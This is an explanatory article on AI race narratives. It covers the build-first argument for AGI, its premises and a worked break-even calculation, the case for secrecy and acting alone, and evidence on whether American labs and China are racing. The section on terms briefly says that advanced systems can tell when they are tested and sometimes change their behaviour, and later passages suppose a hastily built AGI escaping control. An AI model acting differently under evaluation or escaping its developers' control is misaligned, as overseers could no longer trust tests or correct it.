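# Race narratives in AI safety: the argument that one must build AGI first, and its use to justify secrecy and acting alone

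## What a race narrative is

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), a race narrative is the claim that rivals are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and that coming second would be disastrous. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Developers and officials have often gone from the claim that a race exists to the build-first argument, which is that a careful party must build AGI before a less careful or hostile one does. Some who accept this argument add that the careful party should keep its plans private and not wait for others to agree.

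Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), gave an early, short version of the race narrative in an email to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that evening that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange comes from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* prints it in full.

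Altman gives his reasoning in two sentences. He does not explain what Google would do wrong or how close to AGI he thought it was, and he does not raise the possibility of talking to Google. A month later the plan was more definite. In the exchange printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman advised holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed to everything. The two announced OpenAI that December. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk gave a more personal account when he testified as a plaintiff in April 2026. He traced the founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist", someone biased towards his own species. The 2015 emails are better evidence of what the founders were thinking, because Musk was looking back eleven years and, as a plaintiff, had reasons to tell the story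 his way.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The difference matters because people who disagree about where the race ends will not agree on who is winning. The same paper notes that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived.

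Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above us as we stand above frogs or fieldmice. They also describe how it could follow quickly from AGI through a cycle that researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help with research that produces better AI systems, which then help more. Much of the urgency in race narratives comes from this possibility, because a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody can close. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow the cycle.

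Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail in at least two ways. Developers may specify an objective badly, so that the system meets it as written but doesn't do what they meant. Or they may reward the right behaviour in training without learning why the system behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and the difference may appear only once people use the system. Testing is of limited help with this second failure because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

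A race is a situation in which two or more parties each speed up in order to finish before the others. A race narrative is something that people say or believe about that situation. Either can exist without the other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. A laboratory director who wrongly believes that a rival is a year from AGI has the same reason to skip tests as one whose belief is correct. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, similarly holds that a race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

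### Three claims that share one word

Someone who says there is an AI race may mean only that rivals are competing, which hardly anyone disputes. In 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh already pointed to industry research groups competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and to countries such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership. But this kind of competition needs no finish line and can have several winners, as it does among carmakers.

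A stronger claim is that the rivals are competing to be first to AGI. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how such a contest would differ from an ordinary one, whether there would still be room for many winners once AGI seemed imminent, and whether the leader could become unassailable. He left these questions open and noted beside them that "beliefs matter".

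American policy documents use the word "race" for both claims. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", also describes a race with China, but with a different goal. According to its opening lines, which Lawfare quotes, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" sets global standards and reaps the economic and military benefits, none of which requires building AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by one of the narrative's critics, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks described victory as a world that runs on American technology.

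The third claim is that racing is in each rival's own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two parties can each race or hold back. Each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, like this:

1. I race and the other holds back.
2. We both hold back.
3. We both race.
4. I hold back and the other races.

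Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it prefers the first outcome to the second and the third to the fourth. So both race, and both get their third choice when they could have had their second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that this is the real ranking. They argue that racing increases various risks to the racer as well as to everyone else, and makes opponents more likely to race.

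A single change to the ranking is enough to break the logic. Suppose an AGI built in a hurry is likely enough to escape its makers' control that a party would rather both sides hold back than race alone. Racing is then no longer the best response to a rival who holds back. Whether it is still the best response to a rival who is already racing depends on how bad coming second would be and how much danger one more racer adds.

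In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts grants that many people are building AI very fast, but argues that this does not settle whether going fast is the best move, even for a selfish player. She first imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort does not turn it into a chess tournament. She then imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get its horse in before its enemies get theirs in, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. The analogy raises the question of whether seeing other cities do this is enough reason to bring the biggest horse into your own square.

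Grace worries that people cite the importance of winning to excuse doing great harm to others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both excuses depend on what the incentives are, so evidence that people are hurrying cannot support them. Grace calls it an open question whether the horses are full of soldiers, and the image does not settle it. But the image does show that anyone who argues for building first has to address what is inside the horses as well as what the neighbours are doing.

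Critics of racing disagree about whether it serves a participant's own interests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race and accepts that taking part may serve a participant's short-term interests, while leaving humanity worse off. Grace doubts that it serves even those short-term interests. The disagreement matters because parties in a true prisoner's dilemma need an agreement they can enforce on one another, whereas parties who have merely misjudged their own interests might stop once they see the mistake.

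### Who the rival is

The oldest version is about competition between laboratories. Altman's 2015 email is an example, as is a message Musk sent to OpenAI's leaders in February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with him. Musk wrote that the chance of Google's laboratory DeepMind succeeding was growing every year, and that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be sensible caution for one company, but if every company follows the rule, each speeds up in response to rivals it has overestimated.

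In the national version, the United States races China. The Internet Governance Project (2026) observes that the contestants are then whole "nation-state-led systems of political economy" rather than firms competing for profits, and the resulting policies are subsidies, tariffs and attempts to block or handicap the other side's technology. How much it matters who gets there first depends on how one sees the rivalry. The Lowy Institute contrasts two cases from the history of the atomic bomb. It mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. A reader who accepts the comparison has to decide whether AI would be a more important weapon than the bomb and which of the two conflicts the present rivalry resembles.

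OpenAI's founders moved from one version to the other within two years. In July 2017 Musk forwarded them a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, a co-founder, agreed completely. In emails that OpenAI released, Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company and then, at some unknown date, to a government project. The two versions can also coexist. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the superpowers.

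A third version sets careful developers against careless ones, whoever they are. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is an unusual promise for a competitor, since it means being willing to lose the race. It also requires somebody to judge who counts as careful, which OpenAI's founders had found hard even among themselves. In a September 2017 letter, Brockman and his fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the terms he wanted for OpenAI could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same letter, they told him that they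 shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Internal Tech Emails reproduces that letter too, along with Musk's reply that discussions were over.

### How the narrative spread

The laboratory version came first and the national one overtook it in public debate.

- **2010 to 2015.** Hassabis and others founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014. Tom's Hardware judges its success to be probably one of the major reasons for the founding of OpenAI in 2015.
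- **2017.** China's State Council published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from that year.
- **2018.** Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their assessment of the risks of the narrative itself, and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on alignment, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default.
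- **2019.** More objections followed. A study of rhetoric by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists two articles from that year whose titles deny that AI is an arms race at all.
- **2021.** Researchers alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found Anthropic. A national commission under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans".
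- **2022 to 2024.** The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that release, Transformer reports, officials took up the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, found talk of a US–China "AI arms race" increasingly prominent over the preceding five years, despite warnings that it polarised debate and undermined safety.
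- **2025.** The Trump administration kept the race with China and used it to argue for removing regulation.
- **2026.** Calls to slow down became a rival public narrative. The Internet Governance Project described the two in August as being in direct conflict over policy. In September, as Rendall and colleagues record, President Trump was still proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

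## The argument for building first, premise by premise

President Trump's slogan covers only one step of the build-first argument, the claim that the winner takes everything. A party that thinks of itself as careful needs several more steps before it has a reason to build AGI. In its strongest form the argument has six premises, in which "we" are the careful party, whether a company or a country:

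1. A rival will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely settle how things turn out.
3. We would build it more safely than the rival, or would be better custodians of it.
4. By joining the race we do more good, through our chance of winning, than harm, through hurrying everyone.
5. If we gain a lead, we will spend it on safety.
6. No agreement can do the job instead.

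If all six premises hold, we should join the race and try to win it. Few people who use the argument state it this fully. Mateusz, who analyzed the national version for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people usually argue about whether the United States should race and give the other claims less attention.

### The rival and the prize

According to the physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of racing, people who hold this position say that "superintelligence is inevitable because of X" and conclude that their own group had better build it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a reason for this inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he writes. He adds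 that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

If rivals are "nearly as fast," staying out gives the world very little extra time, which strengthens the case for joining. But a company that joins can't then expect to be far ahead, and premise 5 requires a lead that the company can use up.

The best-known statement of premise 2 is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In a passage that *Against racing to AGI* quotes, he predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones and so on. He suggests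 that an army three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The argument also assumes that the loser couldn't defend itself or catch up. In his January essay, Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter an aggressor armed with AI, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them or attack the satellites that detect a launch. He thinks other defences, such as using drones against drones, would work only for a country with comparable AI. The cycle behind an intelligence explosion might also let the leader keep extending its lead, which he calls a "runaway advantage".

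He also fears that several evenly matched powers could each use AI to repress their own people, perhaps permanently. To remove that danger, a democracy would have to not only finish first but also keep the technology from autocracies or use its lead to restrain them.

### Why it should be us

Premise 3 can mean that we are less likely to lose control of AGI, or that we would use it better if we kept control. Companies tend to stress the first and governments the second.

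The shortest company version of the argument is a passage attributed to Anthropic, which a commenter called kouteiheika quoted on Hacker News in December 2025. It describes the firm's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories among those building the most capable systems than to leave that work to developers who care less about safety. A forum comment is a weak source for a company's views, but the passage refers readers to a document that Anthropic did publish.

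That document, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), argues for working at the frontier rather than for finishing first. It says that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some methods for making AI safe work only on large models. Using another company's model as a customer is not enough, because researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings or change its training need to develop models themselves. On this view, a safety-minded organisation has to build its own large models. The document presents rivals mainly as a danger, since "competitive races" could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems.

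The national version of the argument is about who controls the technology. Its best-known form is the "entente strategy" in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In the passages Mateusz quotes, a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI. It would gain "robust military superiority" and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy. Amodei's June 2026 essay repeats the plan in more detail. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and admit less natural allies that met the coalition's standards. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join.

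Amodei acknowledges that the custodians he prefers could be dangerous too. In January he compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can turn on it, and he called for hard limits on what they do to their own citizens. He also named AI companies as a danger in their own right, while admitting that this was awkward for the head of one to say. His premise 3 is therefore only that the coalition is better than the alternative, even if it is dangerous.

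*Against racing to AGI* separates a version of this premise based on national self-interest from a moral one. A government acting from self-interest needs only to believe that its own country would suffer if a rival came to dominate it. Someone who argues that racing is morally right has to believe that the world as a whole would be much better off if that country won.

### Hurrying everyone, and buying time

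*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in TIME, illustrates the problem premise 4 has to overcome. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, which everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person knows that sprinting may break the ice, but he thinks Bob might sprint and that he can do it more carefully than Bob. He may be right about Bob, but his own sprint still puts more strain on the ice.

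Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023. It wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier. It says it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and publicly available AI had narrowed.

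Defenders can also argue that racing harms safety less than it seems to. *Against racing to AGI* presents this argument fairly but rejects its conclusion. If alignment research makes progress mainly when researchers have better models to study, slowing the race also slows that research. Capable AI systems might also do some of the alignment work themselves, as OpenAI once planned with a human-level automated researcher. Extra time before such systems exist would then be less useful than extra time afterwards.

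That makes premise 5 important, because someone has to stop and use the time when it becomes valuable. Amodei's January proposal is to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment. This would slow them for a few years and give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He doesn't think the delay could last longer, because the autocracies will eventually make their own chips. But he also wants democracies to keep moving fast enough to beat the autocracies "comfortably", and they can't use the months they keep as a lead for safety. He accepts that taking care and staying ahead are in real tension.

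On premise 6, Amodei says he can't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal. He thinks regulation and industry standards could manage competition within democracies. So even on his account, premise 6 holds between rival states but not between companies under the same laws. He adds, however, that American policymakers have largely rejected the measures he proposed.

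*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, makes the weaker claim that the world "today" lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. It adds that society may need the option to buy time. If the lack of these tools is the only obstacle, premise 6 could be true now and false in a few years.

### The break-even condition

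Premise 4 compares a gain with a cost, so a little algebra can make it exact. The calculation needs four probabilities:

- p is our chance of being first if we join.
- W is the chance of a good outcome if we win.
- R is the chance of a good outcome if the rival wins after we have joined.
- R0 is the chance of a good outcome if we stay out.

The difference between R and R0 is the effect of our joining the race when the rival still wins. If competition makes the rival hurry and skip precautions, R is lower than R0.

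When we join, we win with probability p and the rival wins with probability 1 − p. The overall chance of a good outcome is therefore

pW + (1 − p)R, which equals R + p(W − R).

If we stay out, the chance is R0. Joining helps only if R + p(W − R) is greater than R0. Subtracting R from both sides gives the break-even condition:

**p(W − R) > R0 − R**

The left side is what we gain by perhaps winning in the rival's place. The right side is what the hurry costs if the rival wins anyway. Here are two cases with invented numbers, which are not estimates of anything:

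| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| W | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| R0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gain, p(W − R) | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Cost, R0 − R | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Verdict | Join | Stay out |

Joining raises the chance of a good outcome from 55 to 56 per cent in the first case and lowers it to about 53 per cent in the second. In both cases we have the same chance of winning and are clearly the better builder, by 20 points in the first and 17 in the second. The verdict changes because W is five points lower and R two points lower in the second case, and nobody can estimate such quantities to within a few points.

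The condition can also be stated as the minimum chance of winning we would need, which is the cost divided by W − R. That minimum is 25 per cent in the first case and about 41 per cent in the second. A party much safer than its rival may still do harm by joining if it is unlikely to win and its presence makes everybody hurry.

To judge whether racing benefits a country, we have to compare it with staying out. As Mateusz points out, a country can finish a race further ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if it had chosen another strategy.

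How large W − R can be depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic's 2023 document describes a range of possibilities. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, so a less careful rival would probably keep control too. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control such a system, so the outcome is bad whichever side wins. A difference in care between builders matters most in the intermediate scenarios, where Anthropic also expects its safety research to have the most influence. Anthropic says that if the pessimistic scenario proved true, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

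### What the formula leaves out

The condition assumes that joining is worthwhile only because we might win. Anthropic's case for frontier research doesn't fit that assumption. If the company's safety methods spread to its competitors, R could be higher than R0, and joining would help even if the company had no chance of finishing first. But for this to happen, the benefit of the shared methods must exceed the harm from the extra competition.

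The calculation also omits the risk of war, unless the probabilities already include it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that expects a rival with AGI to dominate it has a reason to attack before the rival builds it. A government that counts only the risk of losing control of AI would therefore overestimate W and R, and the error would grow as it came closer to building AGI.

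The formula also allows only two choices, joining the race or staying out. Suppose that in the first case we tried for an agreement before choosing either. If success gave an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome, and failure left us outside the race with the original 55 per cent, trying would beat joining as long as the agreement had more than a 4 per cent chance of success. These numbers are also invented, and the threshold is low only because joining beat staying out by one percentage point. If joining had a ten-point advantage, the threshold would be 40 per cent. So someone who relies on premise 6 needs to say how unlikely an agreement is and how much joining would gain over staying out.

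With more than two parties, the gain depends on which rivals' chances of winning we reduce. R is an average over all the rivals who might win if we don't, and the formula assumes that we reduce all their chances by the same proportion. Suppose instead that we reduce only the chance of another careful developer, whose victory would end well 68 per cent of the time. With the first case's other numbers, the gain is 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.68), or 0.006, instead of 0.060. A new laboratory that hires staff and raises money in the same city as its most careful competitor might be in roughly this position.

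The essay in TIME adds that much depends on how others respond. The four probabilities depend partly on what we do, since a rival may speed up when we join the race, or slow down if we show that we will slow down too. The formula also sorts every future into good or bad, without counting a good one as better if it comes sooner. Supporters of racing want speed to count, since AGI that cured diseases ten years earlier would save a great many lives.

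### The company version and the national version

Both versions use the same six premises, but they don't lean on them equally:

| Premise | Company version | National version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rival will build it anyway | Other companies would build it nearly as fast | Authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped |
| 2. The first largely settles the outcome | Needed to justify trying to win, but not to justify doing safety research at the frontier | Needed throughout, because the fear is of domination |
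| 3. We are better | Mainly as safer builders | Mainly as better custodians |
| 4. Joining does more good than harm | The good must exceed the harm of speeding up competitors | The good must exceed the harm of provoking a rival state |
| 5. We would spend the lead | Managers must accept delay while competitors catch up | A government must let its companies slow down while it is ahead |
| 6. No agreement will do | No law or pact can bind the companies in time | No treaty can bind the rival state |

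The national version has a weakness that is hard to see in the general formula. Suppose that two countries are equally good at alignment and differ only in what they would do with an AGI that obeyed them. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that an aligned AGI turns out well 90 per cent of the time if we control it and 50 per cent if the rival does. In this example, we have an even chance of winning the race, and racing lowers the winner's chance of getting alignment right by ten percentage points.

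If alignment is fairly easy, and racing reduces the chance of success from 80 to 70 per cent, joining the race gives a 49 per cent chance of a good outcome, against 40 per cent for staying out. If alignment is hard, and racing reduces the chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent, joining gives 14 per cent, against 15 for staying out. Our advantage over the rival as custodian is the same in both cases, but it matters only if the AGI obeys somebody. People who agree completely about the rival government can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

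Premise 4 is the one premise that both versions need. It states the break-even condition, and if it is false, joining makes things worse than staying out, however bad the rival is. Most of the other premises are reasons for believing it. If premise 1 is false, R0 is higher, because it includes futures in which nobody builds AGI soon and there is time to prepare. If premise 2 is false, W and R are closer together, because the loser can still shape what happens. They are also closer if we are no better than the rival, or if we would use our lead to extend it.

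Premise 6 could be false even if premise 4 is true. Joining the race would then be better than staying out, but an agreement would be better than either. The argument would not justify racing, though it might still justify being ready to race if talks broke down.

### The further steps to secrecy and acting alone

The six premises do not justify secrecy on their own. A developer must also assume that openness would help rivals more than it would help everyone make AI safe. For technical secrecy (withholding research results, methods or trained models), the reasoning is easy to follow, since a careless competitor can use a published method. In 2023, Anthropic gave a slightly different reason for generally not publishing the research that makes its models more capable: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This is a reason to slow everyone down, so it would apply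 even to a company that didn't care about coming first. Anthropic continued to publish safety research.

Strategic secrecy means withholding plans, forecasts and the reasons for them. To justify it, one must also believe that outsiders who knew the plan would speed up or get in the way, and that the harm from this would outweigh the benefit of catching any mistakes they might find. One can accept the build-first argument without believing either. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both published their strategies at length. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei also argues that AI companies should guard their models closely while promptly reporting safety incidents and submitting the most powerful models to outside testing. A company can keep its methods private and still let others check its account of the dangers.

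Acting alone also requires the premise that our judgement of the first six is reliable enough to act on without the consent of the other people who bear the risk. Premise 6 doesn't supply this, because it concerns only agreement with the rival. A laboratory that can't reach a deal with Beijing can still seek consent from its own government, its allies or the public. Amodei's plan would partly require this, since he wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and his coalition depends on many states acting together.

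The July 2026 statement says companies and countries are under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". There is no such pressure against speeding up unilaterally, although that is also a decision one party makes for everybody. A defender could answer that a careful party that slows down alone gives up its place to someone worse, while one that speeds up keeps the chance to do better. But this relies on premise 4, and the careful party would be the only one checking whether that premise is true.

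## Whether rivals are racing to AGI now

The first premise of the build-first argument is that a rival will build AGI soon, whatever we do. This means both that the rival is trying to build AGI now and may soon succeed, and that it would build AGI anyway if we stayed out. Stated goals, budgets and released models are good evidence on the first claim but much weaker evidence on the second, because nobody can observe a world in which we stay out. The evidence also differs greatly between American companies and the Chinese state.

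### The American companies

The American laboratories say openly that they are pursuing superintelligence. Altman has written that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI and is starting to aim for superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product". Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) collected these statements in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and found that the number of projects openly aiming at superintelligence had risen markedly.

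They also quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company raising money has reasons to make the prize sound large, so the pitch is imperfect evidence of what its managers believed. Spending is harder to fake, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke put the leading companies' combined investment in AGI at hundreds of billions of dollars in their article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. Some of that money would probably go into data centres even if nobody believed in AGI, because companies use the same chips to serve today's customers.

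No laboratory stays ahead for long. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who is now a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. He also writes that in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention for its skill at cyberattacks and defence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, matched it in new tests. Graylin concludes that software leads are temporary. A manager at one of these companies could also conclude that pausing for a few months would mean falling behind.

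People who disagree about whether China is racing to AGI agree that companies are. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the race "is being run between U.S. companies". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also describes a race among a handful of companies, limited only by money and physical constraints, though he thinks the superpowers are racing as well. If the rival in premise 1 is another American laboratory, there is little doubt that it is trying to build AGI.

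### Two meanings of "it will be built anyway"

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives the technology "a veneer of inevitability" by implying that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. The institute, which is critical of the industry, thinks this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. But people who call AGI inevitable may mean two different things.

They may mean that someone will build it eventually, and there is a reasonable case for this. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and they expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. But that could take a long time. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, although estimated dates have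 quickly moved earlier since then. Someone could be certain that AGI is coming and still think that our joining the race would bring it forward by ten years.

The stronger meaning is that AGI will be built at about the same time without us. The build-first argument depends on something close to this, because a delay of several years would give the world time to prepare and so raise R0, the chance of a good outcome if we stay out.

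The stronger claim is plausible for a single company among several near-equals because, as Amodei says, the others would be nearly as fast. The claim gets weaker as more companies stop, because fewer near-equals remain. If every American laboratory stopped, none would remain, and the date of AGI would depend on how fast everyone else could build it without them. Each of five companies could therefore say truthfully that its leaving the race would change almost nothing, even though it would change a great deal if all five left.

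The gap between the leader and its rivals does not show how fast the rivals would go alone. For illustration, suppose the leader is 24 months from AGI and a follower is four months behind, so the follower has 28 months of work left at the leader's pace. If the leader stops today and the follower can keep up that pace alone, AGI arrives in 28 months, four months later than it would have. If the follower works at half that pace without a leader to learn from, AGI arrives in 56 months, 32 months later than it would have. The gap measured today is four months in both cases.

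So it matters a good deal how much followers learn from leaders. They can read published papers or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They also learn which expensive ideas are worth trying by seeing that a competitor has made one work. Graylin rejects the claim that Chinese laboratories owe most of their progress to copying. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that American laboratories distil one another's models too. Cursor based one of its own coding models on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Graylin's evidence makes it unlikely that Chinese progress would stop if American progress did, but it doesn't show that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed.

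Rivals may also not want to keep racing. Grace objects on the AI Impacts blog that people who justify racing presume their rivals are "immovably committed" to winning. Premise 1 includes this presumption in the words "whatever we do". A competitor that is hurrying because we are does not fit the premise, however fast it is going.

### China's plans and spending

In July 2025 President Trump embraced the idea of an AI race with China. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the race as having "no clear prize or finish line". Lawfare quotes other American officials who were just as definite as Trump. Vice President Vance warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said military AI "is going to be a race". Hegseth was talking about putting AI into military systems, which a country can do quickly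 without trying to build AGI.

China's main AI plan, the AI Plus initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI across industries, much as the government's Internet Plus programme did with the internet from 2015, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

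China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the government to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This shows that the Chinese state has some interest in AGI, but exploring several paths is far less than a crash programme. Translation adds some uncertainty, because the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches human beings.

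Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI at scale. The Wire China article likewise finds no sign of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. Beijing is trying to increase the supply of computing power and data for firms of all sizes, which spreads resources that a state sprint to AGI would concentrate.

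Chinese developers also have less money. Zhipu AI, one of the country's best-known start-ups, has raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because it sets one start-up's total funding against a single investor's stake in another company and leaves out Alibaba, which can pay for AI research from the rest of its business. Amadori and colleagues cite a government announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in public money for AI and robotics. Much of that could go to factory robots, so the total is a poor guide to spending on AGI.

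Beijing's treatment of American chips is harder to reconcile with a sprint. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none there by spring 2026. If the Chinese government thought AGI was two years away and decisive, it would hardly restrict purchases of the best chips it could get. It might do so if it expected a contest lasting decades, because the restriction gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. The policy is good evidence against a sprint but doesn't show much about China's long-term ambitions.

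Part of the explanation may be that Chinese experts expect a different route to AGI. Several prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most influential policy advisers regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. Another part is that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would therefore make no sense for them to bet everything on scale. These explanations may not last, since chips may become easier to get and advisers may change their minds if current methods keep working.

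These accounts are not independent of one another. Transformer's history is based on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the Wire China article. Graylin's background is in business, so his similar conclusions add some independent support, but he too is arguing for a change in American policy.

### How close the Chinese companies are

Some leading Chinese companies have the same goal as OpenAI, but less money to pursue it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. So the claim that China is not racing to AGI is accurate, at most, about the state.

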